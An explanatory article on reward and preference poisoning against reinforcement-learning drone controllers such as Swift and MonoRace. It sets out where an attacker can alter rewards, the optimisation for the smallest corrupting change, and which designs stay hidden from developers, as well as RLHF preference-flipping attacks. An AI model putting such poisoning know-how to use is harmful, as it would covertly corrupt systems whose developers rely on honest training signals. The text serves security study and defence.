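# Corrupted reward signals and the manipulation of reinforcement learning policies in autonomous drones

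## What is the reward in a learning drone, and who could tamper with it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions score higher. Engineers use this method, mostly in simulation, to train small neural networks that fly drones, and some of these networks have beaten champion human pilots in races. The network learns what counts as good flying only from the reward, so a person who can alter the reward during training can teach it to fly in a way its designers never intended. Researchers call this deliberate tampering reward poisoning. Most of the evidence about it comes from theory, simulated control tasks and games, and only a small part comes from drones.

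*Counter a Drone in a Complex Neighborhood Area by Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that learns to chase another drone through a simulated neighbourhood. At each step, the learning program, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of three actions: fly straight ahead at 4 metres a second, turn left, or turn right. It then receives a reward signal, a number it learns to maximise over time. Catching the target brings +100, hitting an obstacle or leaving the permitted area brings −100, and every step in between brings −1, which discourages delay. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what the drone observes to what it does. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the many internal numbers that determine its output.

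The quantity that training maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole flight or episode. A drone that flies for 30 intermediate steps and then catches its target has a return of 100 − 30 = 70. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the discounted return as

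$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same chase is worth about 48 instead of 70, because the +100 comes late. Discounting thus favors a quick catch, as the −1 per step already does.

A Q-value is the return expected from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose that flying straight leads to the catch after 30 intermediate steps. Without discounting, its Q-value is 70. Turning left and then back again wastes two steps before the same chase begins, so the Q-value of turning left is 68. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value flies straight, on the strength of a difference of 2, and somebody who added 3 to the reward for turning left in that one state would reverse the order. The damage need not stay in one place either. Q-values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation,

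$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \,\right],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the next action. Each value contains the value that follows it, so an altered reward also changes the Q-values of the states that lead up to it.

### The reward of a racing drone, term by term

Rewards for real aircraft have more parts. The best-documented example is Swift, a quadcopter that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced against three human champions on a track of seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races. Its policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and attitude, 12 for the corners of the next gate relative to the drone, and 4 for the previous action. It puts out four numbers, the total thrust and the desired rates of rotation about three axes. At every step of training the reward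 was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}} .$$

The progress term is $\lambda_1 (d_{t-1} - d_t)$, where $d$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate and $\lambda_1$ is a weight that the designers choose. When the term is summed over the approach to a gate, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total depends only on how much closer the drone is at the end than at the start. A drone that backs away and returns therefore gains nothing. This property is easy to destroy, because a version of the formula that ignored backward steps would look almost the same in code but would reward the drone for flying back and forth in front of a gate.

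The perception term, $\lambda_2 \exp(\lambda_3 \delta_{\text{cam}}^4)$, depends on the angle $\delta_{\text{cam}}$ between the camera's axis and the centre of the next gate. Because $\lambda_3$ is negative, the term is largest when the camera points straight at the gate, hardly changes for small errors and falls quickly for large ones. Racing does not strictly require this term, but Kaufmann and colleagues included it because a drone that keeps the gate in view estimates its own position better.

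The term $r^{\text{cmd}}$ encourages smoothness by combining the commanded rotation rates with the squared change in command from one step to the next. The crash term subtracts 5.0 when the drone hits a gate or the ground, and the episode then ends. Ending the episode probably matters more than the penalty, because the drone loses all the reward it would have earned on the rest of the lap.

How the drone flies depends on the ratios between these terms. Multiplying all of them by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, but if only the perception weight rose tenfold, a drone following the best policy would fly more slowly to keep its camera on the gate. A tamperer can therefore change how the drone flies by altering one weight and leaving the formula intact.

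Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy network and a value network together. The value network forecasts the return, and the algorithm uses the forecast to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. One hundred simulated drones flew in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation. This produced about 33,000 rewards a second, too many for a person to inspect.

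### Learned flight since Swift

Swift's makers fitted its race track with a motion-capture system and used it to collect data for tuning. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that did without motion capture and relied on a single camera and a motion sensor. It won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, and reached 28 metres a second. Its policy has only three layers of 64 neurons and commands the motors directly, 500 times a second. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, described the result as the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition. Another learned policy, *SkyDreamer* (2025), flew the same type of drone from camera images that a network had reduced to outlines of the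 gates, without separately estimating the drone's position. Human pilots still win some races. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reported that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone in January 2026 in the last heat of a best-of-nine final, after the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

The MonoRace reward has eight terms to Swift's four. It keeps progress, camera aim and a crash penalty (now 10), but caps the progress counted in each step, which in effect sets a top speed. It adds a bonus for passing a gate and penalties for passing off-centre, for fast rotation and for abrupt or very low motor commands. During the competition, the team trained several networks with different reward weights and different amounts of randomness in the simulated physics. The fastest completed the two-lap course in 16.56 seconds. The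 most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The team varied several settings at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it does show how much designers rely on small changes like these to make the same aircraft faster or more reliable.

### When tampering can have an effect

After training, Kaufmann and colleagues put only the policy network on the drone, without the value network or the reward function. The policy's weights are fixed, and it turns observations into commands without anything on board computing a reward. Changing the reward formula shortly before a race would therefore not affect how the drone flies.

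A corrupted reward can therefore affect a policy only while its weights are still changing. The longest such period is initial training, but weights also change during fine-tuning, which may need very little new data. Swift's makers recorded three real flights, about 50 seconds in all, used them to make the simulator more realistic, and then trained the policy for another 20 million simulated steps. Teams also train new networks from the weights of old ones. The MonoRace network that beat the human champions started from a slower network's weights, so a fault planted in the slower network could have carried over unless the further training removed it.

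A drone could also keep learning in service. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of learned control, describes Neural-Fly, a system that adapts during flight and stays stable in winds above 12 metres a second. Neural-Fly corrects its model of the wind's forces rather than maximising a reward, but it shows that a drone's controller can keep changing after delivery. Swift and MonoRace flew with fixed policies, and in systems built like them an attacker could poison rewards only before take-off.

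### Following a reward from the simulator to the weights

In each step of Swift's training, the simulator moves the drone forward by a fraction of a second. The reward code then computes $r_t$ from the old and new distances to the gate, the camera angle, the command and any collision. The training program stores $r_t$ with the observation and the action. After collecting a batch of steps, it compares the rewards that followed each action with the value network's forecast, and changes the policy's weights to make actions that did better than forecast more probable.

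Algorithms that learn Q-values instead draw stored steps at random and move the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target, typically $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If somebody has added 3 to the stored reward, the target is 3 too high. In its standard form, neither kind of algorithm checks where the reward came from.

The reward code is the most powerful place to interfere, since a reversed sign or one altered weight affects every step of training. It is also among the best guarded. The attacker has to be a member of the development team, an intruder on its machines, or a supplier of software that the team installs. An attack through a supplier is plausible, because the makers of both racing drones built on openly distributed training libraries. Someone with this much access could also replace the finished network, but poisoning the reward has the advantage that the team's own training run produces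 the corrupted network.

An attacker who controls the simulator has similar power over the reward without changing its formula. The code computes progress from the simulated position of the gate, so if the gate is half a metre out of place, a correct formula gives wrong rewards. A malicious simulator can also alter the rewards directly. The attacker must have supplied or modified the simulation software, which is more plausible when a developer downloads a simulator than when the team writes its own training environment, as with MonoRace.

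An attacker could also target stored experience. Algorithms that learn Q-values often keep a large memory of past steps, the replay buffer, and reuse each step many times, so a single altered reward can influence many updates. Swift's algorithm works on recently collected batches, which leaves an attacker less time. In both cases the attacker needs write access to the memory or disk that holds the data. Developers often rent cloud computers for training and storage, and these have vulnerabilities of their own, according to a survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023). Lei and colleagues discuss this mainly as a danger to privacy, however, and an attacker who can read records can't necessarily alter them.

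Logged flight data leaves the laboratory, and more people can reach it. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025), a survey of civilian off-the-shelf drones, describes flight logs stored in onboard memory or on removable cards. Someone who handles the drone between flights could change them. The effect depends on how the developers use the logs. If they train a policy directly on recorded steps and rewards, altering the recorded rewards is reward poisoning in the full sense. Swift's developers instead used 800 to 1,000 logged samples to correct the simulated physics, averaging the five nearest samples for each prediction. In a data set that small, one false sample could account for about a fifth of the average in nearby predictions. It would distort the drone's simulated motion, and affect the rewards only as a consequence.

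Some designs would send feedback over a link, for example from a ground station that scores the flight to a drone that learns on board. To tamper with this feedback, an attacker must intercept messages, change them and get past any authentication. Rout and Kumar list radio, Wi-Fi, cellular and satellite connections between drones and the ground, and count the communication module among a drone's attack surfaces, along with its hardware, software and sensors. Lei and colleagues consider attacks on network links a real possibility in reinforcement learning because these systems share and transmit data. Swift did not face this risk because its policy learned on one workstation and no reward crossed a radio link. When several drones learn together through federated reinforcement learning, they exchange model updates instead of raw data, and an attacker who controls one drone can submit a false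 update.

### Poisoning human comparisons

Some goals, such as making a flight over a crowd look considerate, are hard to write as a formula. Developers can instead show people two behaviours, ask which is better, and train a policy on the answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is best known from chatbots. It gives attackers another way to manipulate the policy, because they can falsify the answers without touching any reward.

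Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how such an attack behaves when the data consist of a fixed set of comparisons and the attacker can only reverse some of the answers. They studied a method that fits the policy to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and a simple class of policy whose preferences are linear in a set of features. For comparison $i$, let $o_i$ be +1 or −1 according to which option the person preferred, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two options, and let $\beta$ be a setting of the training method. Reversing the answer changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by exactly

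$$\Delta g_i = o_i\, \beta\, \Delta\psi_i .$$

The change in the gradient from reversing an answer does not depend on the policy's current weights. The weights enter the gradient before and after the reversal through two factors that always add up to one, so they cancel in the difference. Each reversal therefore has an effect of known size and direction. The attacker must find the smallest set of reversals whose effects add up to the amount needed for training to produce the target policy, which is the one the attacker wants the agent to learn.

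The features have length at most 1, so the difference between two of them has length at most 2, and a single reversal can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. If $g^\dagger$ is the clean gradient at the target policy, an exact attack therefore needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert / (2\beta)$ reversals. A target close to what the clean data would produce usually has a smaller $g^\dagger$ and so tends to need fewer reversals. It may still be unreachable if no combination of the available reversals cancels $g^\dagger$, and deciding whether such a combination exists is in general computationally hard. Attackers who add invented comparisons escape that restriction, but Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which the number of additions had to grow in proportion to the size of the original data set.

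Yang and colleagues consider the reversal of answers practically plausible, and the access it requires does seem easier to obtain than most, since the people who supply comparisons are often outsiders with no other access to the system. Their experiments used artificial data and a public collection of human preferences about text, and did not involve drones. A drone's policy is also a neural network rather than a linear model, so the effect of one reversal generally depends on the current weights, which makes the attack harder to calculate in advance.

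### What the attacker knows, and when the attacker acts

An attacker needs knowledge of the system as well as access to the rewards. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the environment or the learning algorithm, while in a black-box attack, the attacker must infer what they need from observed data, such as the agent's actions and the rewards that follow. Yang and colleagues' attack is white-box because its calculations use the whole set of comparisons, the features and the training settings.

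Much of this knowledge is public for drones described in published papers. Kaufmann and colleagues gave the form of every term in Swift's reward. Bahnam and colleagues published the reward weights for each of their competition networks, along with the drone's physical parameters and the settings of the learning algorithm. A reader of their paper has much of what a white-box attack requires but no way to change a reward. An employee of a cloud provider, on the other hand, might be able to alter stored numbers without knowing what they stand for. Theoretical attacks often assume both knowledge and access, and results that depend on both are weak evidence of what an attacker with only one could do.

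An attacker can alter rewards while the drone is interacting with its environment or after its flights have been recorded. During interaction, the attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs and must decide on a change before the agent moves on. The attacker may waste effort because future steps are unknown, but the agent's behavior changes as it learns from the altered rewards, so the attacker can steer it into situations where further changes have more effect. With completed trajectories, the attacker can look through all the data and choose the most useful changes without time pressure, but cannot make the drone visit a state it never visited.

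### Spoofing, bad rewards and reward exploitation

Several other failures can make a drone fly wrongly, and reports of them can sound like reward poisoning. Lei and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to distinguish the kinds of attack. One attacker forces the car to turn right when it should go straight. Another makes it perceive a car that does not exist. Only the third poisons the reward, by changing it from +1 to −1 for an action, which alters the policy itself.

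Sensor spoofing, the drone equivalent of the imaginary car, gives false observations to a policy that may be sound. It does not itself change the policy's weights, so a drone that is not learning behaves as before once the false signal stops. Bad observations occurred by accident at the Abu Dhabi competition, where electrical interference from a long camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten MonoRace flights. The drone could complete the course with half its images damaged, because its software rejected readings that disagreed with its prediction. Two of the flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely and the other with 75% of the images corrupted. Rejecting bad readings protects the drone's estimate of its position, but it would not correct a policy that had learned from false rewards to steer at the edge of the gate.

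The two attacks overlap when a drone learns during real flights and computes its reward from its own sensors, because false position readings then corrupt both the observation and the reward. Swift and MonoRace avoided this by learning from simulated positions.

A badly specified reward can produce harmful behavior without an attacker. An early MonoRace policy switched its motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, and the motors overheated. The reward code worked as written, but it did not penalize abrupt changes of command, and the fastest flying found in training relied heavily on them. Bahnam and colleagues tried a penalty on low motor commands, found that a penalty on large changes worked better, and used that from then on.

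In reward exploitation, the agent earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The overheating policy does not quite fit, since it did race. The pursuit drone's reward is a clearer case, at least on paper. Suppose the only terms are +100 for a catch, −100 for a collision and −1 per step, with no discounting. A catch after 201 intermediate steps then returns −101, while flying into a wall one step away returns about −100. When the target is far enough away, crashing immediately scores higher than catching it. The designers would have introduced this flaw by accident, but an attacker could create it on purpose by raising the penalty for each step, and the resulting policy would be identical. To tell sabotage from a design mistake, an investigator would have to find out who changed the reward code, and when.

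## How does a changed reward produce a changed policy?

A false reward changes how a drone flies only if it changes which action looks best in some state. For the best possible policy, the Q-values obey a version of the Bellman equation that contains a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right].$$

The maximum means that after action $a$ the agent takes the best action in every later state. Suppose an attacker adds $c$ to a reward $k$ steps ahead on the drone's best course. The Q-value of the next action on that course rises by $\gamma^k c$, because each step back multiplies the change by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 3$, the rise is 2.97 one step before the reward, 2.71 ten steps before it and 1.10 a hundred steps before it. If the drone has a one-in-five chance of reaching the altered state, the rise is a fifth as large.

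Reward cuts change earlier Q-values less than bonuses do, because the agent can avoid the action whose reward was cut. In the earlier pursuit example, flying straight was worth 70 and turning left 68. If an attacker takes 3 off the reward for flying straight in that state, its Q-value falls to 67, but the state is still worth 68 because the drone can turn left. Earlier Q-values therefore fall by at most 2, and a deeper cut to the same reward would not lower them further.

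A learning agent does not solve this equation in one go. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the attacker's change $\delta$ into the update rule of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right].$$

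The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one step moves the entry. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 3$, the first altered step raises the entry for its action by 0.3. The entry for the previous action does not change until the agent repeats that action in the same state, and then it rises by only about 0.03. The effect of a false reward spreads backwards one visit at a time, while unaltered rewards on later visits gradually erase it. An attacker who tampers during training therefore usually has to repeat the change many times.

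Small changes to the reward can add up. Zhang and colleagues proved that if no single change exceeds a per-step cap $\Delta$, the Q-table eventually stays within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct values, which is $100\Delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. An attacker could reach this limit by adding $\Delta$ to every reward in a task without an end, but this would not change the policy, because all the Q-values would rise by the same amount and the order of the actions would stay the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that in tasks that do end, a bonus on every step can make the agent delay the ending.

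### Reward changes that leave the policy alone

Engineers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning. This practice, reward shaping, can change the best policy by accident. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of additions that cannot. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

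$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added, which is how *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the result. Over a flight of $T$ steps, the discounted additions therefore sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term fades as $T$ grows. In tasks that end, the designer can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero. What remains depends only on where the flight began, so all policies gain or lose the same amount. For Q-values, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the result as

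$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtraction is the same for every action in a state, so the best action does not change. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that starts from different Q-values and gets no extra rewards.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other such change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environments. An attacker has to use one of these other changes, but most honest engineers use them too. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has relied on simpler shaping terms that lack the guarantee. Between one gate and the next, the progress term in Swift's reward has the safe form except for a missing factor $\gamma$. The camera and smoothness terms do not have that form.

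Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, compared shaping with poisoning in a tiny artificial world. It has two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying pays 1, moving pays 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The rewards and Q-values are the same in both states:

| Version | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving |
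|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Both changes alter every reward by exactly 1. Shaping lowers both rewards and the agent still stays put, whereas poisoning lowers one and raises the other, and the agent moves at every step. The size of a change is therefore little help in predicting its effect unless one also knows its direction.

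### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed looks for the smallest change that installs the target policy. Ma and colleagues wrote this down for a learner that works from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates the environment from the records and then computes the best policy for its estimate. Let $r$ be the list of original rewards, $r'$ the altered list, $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy and $\varepsilon$ a margin. The attacker solves

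$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{r'}\;\; & \lVert r' - r \rVert \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \hat R(s,a) = \text{average of } r' \text{ over the records of } (s,a), \\
& Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\left[\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s')) \,\right], \\
& Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint describes how the learner estimates rewards. If ten records show the same action in the same state, changing the reward in one of them by 1 moves the estimate by only 0.1. The second is the Bellman equation, with the target policy's action in place of the maximum. This substitution is valid because the last constraint guarantees that the target action is the best one. The estimated probabilities $\hat P$ of reaching each next state come from the records, and the attacker does not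 change them.

The last constraint makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\varepsilon$ in every state. Without a margin, a tie would satisfy the attacker's constraints, and the learner could break it either way. Requiring the target action only to be strictly better would not work either, because any successful change could be made slightly smaller and still succeed, so there would be no smallest solution.

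The double bars stand for a measure of size, and the attacker chooses which measure to use. Adding up the absolute changes gives the attack budget, and minimising it tends to concentrate the tampering in a few rewards. Minimising the largest single change makes each change as hard to notice as possible but may require many changes. Ma and colleagues mostly used the square root of the sum of squares, which counts every change but weights large ones heavily.

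All the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so standard software can find the true optimum. Ma and colleagues also proved that a solution always exists. The attacker can assign a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ to every target action and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ to every other action. The Q-values are then $\varepsilon$ and 0, which gives exactly the required margin. This crude solution replaces every reward in the data, and the optimisation searches for one that changes the rewards less. The proof assumes that the attacker may change rewards without limit, and a per-step cap can make the attack impossible.

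### Two routes to the same place

In a hypothetical example, a drone can take an approved route with a reward of 1.0 per step or a detour with a reward of 0.9 per step, and each takes 10 steps. Without discounting, the returns are 10 and 9, so a drone trained on the uncorrupted rewards learns to take the approved route. The attacker wants the detour's return to exceed the approved route's by 0.5.

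The approved route returns 10 and the detour returns 9. For the detour to lead by 0.5, the attacker has to shift the difference by 1.5, or 0.15 for each of the 10 steps. The attacker can cut the approved route's reward by 0.15 a step, which makes the returns 8.5 and 9, or raise the detour's reward by 0.15 a step, which makes them 10 and 10.5. The attacker can also cut the approved route's reward and raise the detour's by 0.075 a step each, which makes the returns 9.25 and 9.75.

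If the attacker lowers each reward on the approved route by $x$ and raises each reward on the detour by $x$, the approved route returns $10 - 10x$ and the detour $9 + 10x$. The detour has the higher return only if $20x > 1$, so $x$ must exceed 0.05. At exactly 0.05 both routes return 9.5. Varying the changes from step to step doesn't lower this limit, because twenty rewards that each change by at most 0.05 can close a gap of at most 1. An attacker who changes the rewards on only one route needs more than 0.1 a step.

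Counting each reward once, all three designs use the same total of 1.5. The attacker could even put the whole 1.5 into one step of the approved route, which would leave nine of its ten rewards honest but make the tenth −0.5. Judged by the largest single change, the two-sided design is the smallest. During training, however, the attacker pays for every altered step that the drone actually flies. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 flights and, because it soon learns to prefer the detour, takes the approved route on only 50 of them:

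| Design | Reported return, approved route | Reported return, detour | Total alteration over 1,000 flights | Average reported return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on approved route | 8.5 | 9.0 | 75 | 8.975 | 9.05 |
| Bonus on detour | 10.0 | 10.5 | 1,425 | 10.475 | 9.05 |
| Both | 9.25 | 9.75 | 750 | 9.725 | 9.05 |

The total falsification is $50 \times 10 \times 0.15 = 75$ for the penalty and $950 \times 10 \times 0.15 = 1{,}425$ for the bonus, nineteen times as much for the same policy. The penalty requires less because the drone learns to avoid the rewards that the attacker has to falsify.

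The two designs also look different to the developers. With the penalty, the reported return for every detour flight is the true value of 9, and only the 50 flights on the approved route contain false numbers. Developers who know that the task should yield 10 may still wonder why the drone settles on a route that earns less. With the bonus, reported returns rise to 10.5, higher than any flight could earn without tampering, so training appears to have gone unusually well even though the true return has dropped to 9. A bonus for each step has another drawback if the drone can lengthen the detour, because the drone then earns more by lingering there. A single bonus of 1.5 on arrival would avoid that.

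The comparison depends on how often the drone flew each route. If it had tried both equally often, the bonus alone or the penalty alone would have required a total reward change of 750. In logs from a drone that already flew well, the proportions might be reversed, with 950 flights on the approved route and 50 on the detour. The bonus would then require a total change of 75, and the penalty 1,425. An attacker who corrupts live training therefore tends to prefer penalties, while one who corrupts recorded flights may do better by adding bonuses to actions the drone rarely took.

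### Poisoning recorded data

The attacker that Ma and colleagues studied can read all the recorded data and knows the learner's algorithm (a white-box attack), but it changes only the rewards. The size of the change it needs depends mainly on how bad the target policy is. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. The smallest per-step cap on reward changes that still lets the attack succeed lies between $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)D$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)D$. The factor of one half appears, as in the two-sided design, because the attacker can raise rewards for the target action and lower them for its rivals at once. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the upper limit is 199 times the lower, so the bounds give only a rough idea of the change needed before the attacker solves the full problem.

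In one test, an agent had to cross a grid of cells to a goal. The reward was −1 for an ordinary cell, −10 for a hazardous cell and 2 for the goal, and the best path went around the hazards. By changing the rewards, an attacker got the agent to take a shorter path through the hazards. The changes had a size of 2.64, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

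When Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of absolute changes instead, the attack altered a single reward. It added 3.27 to the reward for choosing "up" at the goal, where the agent stays forever once it arrives. The agent could then collect the extra 3.27 at every later step, and discounting made it worth arriving sooner, even by crossing two hazardous cells. Changing the reward at the end of the path therefore reversed the agent's decisions at the beginning. The attack works only if the learner keeps counting rewards after arrival, which it could not do if the episode ended at the goal, as it does in the pursuit task.

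The experiment closest to flight used a simulated vehicle with a linear quadratic regulator. This standard controller is designed for systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the loss to be minimised is quadratic. The best control is then $a = Ks + k$, a fixed matrix of gains multiplied by the state, plus a constant term. The vehicle was a point of mass 1 moving on a plane with friction and a little random noise. Its state was its two position and two velocity coordinates, and the controller set a force every 0.1 seconds. The reward, the negative of the loss, fell as distance from the origin, speed and force increased, so a good controller would drive the vehicle to the origin and stop it there.

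Ma and colleagues recorded 400 steps of a vehicle moving under random forces. The learner used these records to estimate the vehicle's motion and the loss, then computed its controller from those estimates. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near the point (0, 1), and the poisoned data produced a controller that matched the target to every digit the paper gives. The gains $K$ hardly changed, but the constant push went from practically zero to 1.35 in the second direction, which moved the resting point by one unit.

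The changes had a size of 0.73, about 0.65% of the original rewards' size of 112.94. A typical reward of about 5.6 changed by about 0.04. When the attacker instead minimised the sum of absolute changes, only 10 of the 400 rewards changed, and the sum was 5.44, compared with 2,088.57 for the original rewards.

These numbers show that a little tampering can be enough, but the set-up favoured the attacker. The learner fitted all 400 rewards with one quadratic formula that had fewer than twenty free parameters, so a small, coordinated set of changes could shift the whole formula. A neural network fits its data less rigidly, and a drone has to balance and turn as well as push itself across a plane. The attacker was also restricted, because the target policy had to be a linear rule that is optimal for some quadratic loss. This would rule out a command such as "swerve only near this building".

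### Target policies during live training

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) extended the problem to an agent that learns while the attacker interferes. They scored each policy by its average reward per step and required the target policy to beat every other policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. Even a small world with 100 states and two actions has about $10^{30}$ other policies, too many to check one by one. They proved that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state, of which there are 100 here. If the target beats its neighbours, one can start from any other policy and restore the target's action in one state after another without lowering the score, until only one state differs. The result is a neighbour, so no other policy can score higher than the best neighbour. The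 proof assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, which many flight tasks would not satisfy.

This simplification leads to an exact formula for the penalty design. If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, the best attack lowers the reward for any other action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho_{s,a} - \rho^\dagger + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right),$$

where $\rho^\dagger$ is the target's original score, $\rho_{s,a}$ is the score of the neighbour that takes $a$ in $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of its time that this neighbour spends in $s$. If the neighbour earns 0.2 more a step, the margin is 0.1 and the agent spends a quarter of its time in that state, the cut is $0.3/0.25 = 1.2$. Rarely visited states need deeper cuts, because a mistake there has little effect on the average.

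Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states in which the agent could go left or right. Its move succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise it landed in a random state. The attacker wanted the agent to go right in every state. The learner used an algorithm whose share of mistakes shrinks over time, but the attacker did not know which algorithm it was. Under the penalty design, the learner adopted the target policy, and the average amount by which the attacker changed rewards per step fell towards zero. A more general attack, which could also change the rewards for target actions, needed smaller individual changes. But it had to keep altering rewards even after the learner adopted the target policy, so the total amount of change grew in proportion to the length of training.

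With some learners, the penalty design requires the attacker to keep falsifying rewards. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the same work, with a Q-learning agent that never stopped trying random actions. The average amount of tampering fell and then levelled off, because the attacker had to give another false reward each time the agent randomly departed from the target. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) required the attacker, as in the penalty design, to leave the reward unchanged when the learner takes the target action. They found that in some environments no attack can then succeed with only a little tampering.

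A successful attack can cause the victim a large loss. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this loss for a four-state chain of the same kind, scoring each policy by what amounts to a weighted average reward per step. The attacker's target policy scored 0.11 on the poisoned rewards but −0.42 on the true ones, where the best policy scored 0.34. They also designed a defence that exploits the attacker's effort to change the rewards as little as possible.

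### Changing the dynamics instead

An attacker can also leave the rewards unchanged and alter what happens after an action. In a drone simulator, the attacker could add a gust of wind after every left turn. This affects the second term of the Bellman equation. If the attacker shifts a probability $p$ from a next state with value $V_{\text{high}}$ to one with value $V_{\text{low}}$, the action's Q-value falls by $\gamma p\,(V_{\text{high}} - V_{\text{low}})$.

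Changing the dynamics is less dependable than changing rewards because it doesn't work when all states are worth about the same. In the ICML version of the four-state experiment, Rakhsha and colleagues could always reach the target policy by altering rewards, though larger margins required larger changes. They found no way to reach it through the dynamics once the margin exceeded 0.85. A dynamics attack is also harder to compute, because changing the dynamics changes how often the agent visits each state. For a chain of 100 states, an optimal reward attack took 0.8 seconds to compute and an approximate dynamics attack took 157 seconds.

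Rakhsha and colleagues showed on the four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task that changing both rewards and transition probabilities can require a much smaller total weighted change than changing either alone. The size of the reduction depends on the weights, and they weighted a unit of reward three times as heavily as a unit of probability. With those weights and $\gamma = 0.99$, shifting probability is more efficient than changing reward when the two next states differ in value by more than about 0.67. The appropriate weights would be very different for an attacker who could edit stored rewards but not the simulator's physics.

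## How much tampering is needed, and when is it impossible?

An attacker may face a cap on the change to the reward at each step, or a cap on the total of all changes, called the attack budget. The per-step cap matters most when the developers would notice an unusual reward. The attack budget matters most when every change takes resources or carries risk, for example because the attacker has to intercept a message each time.

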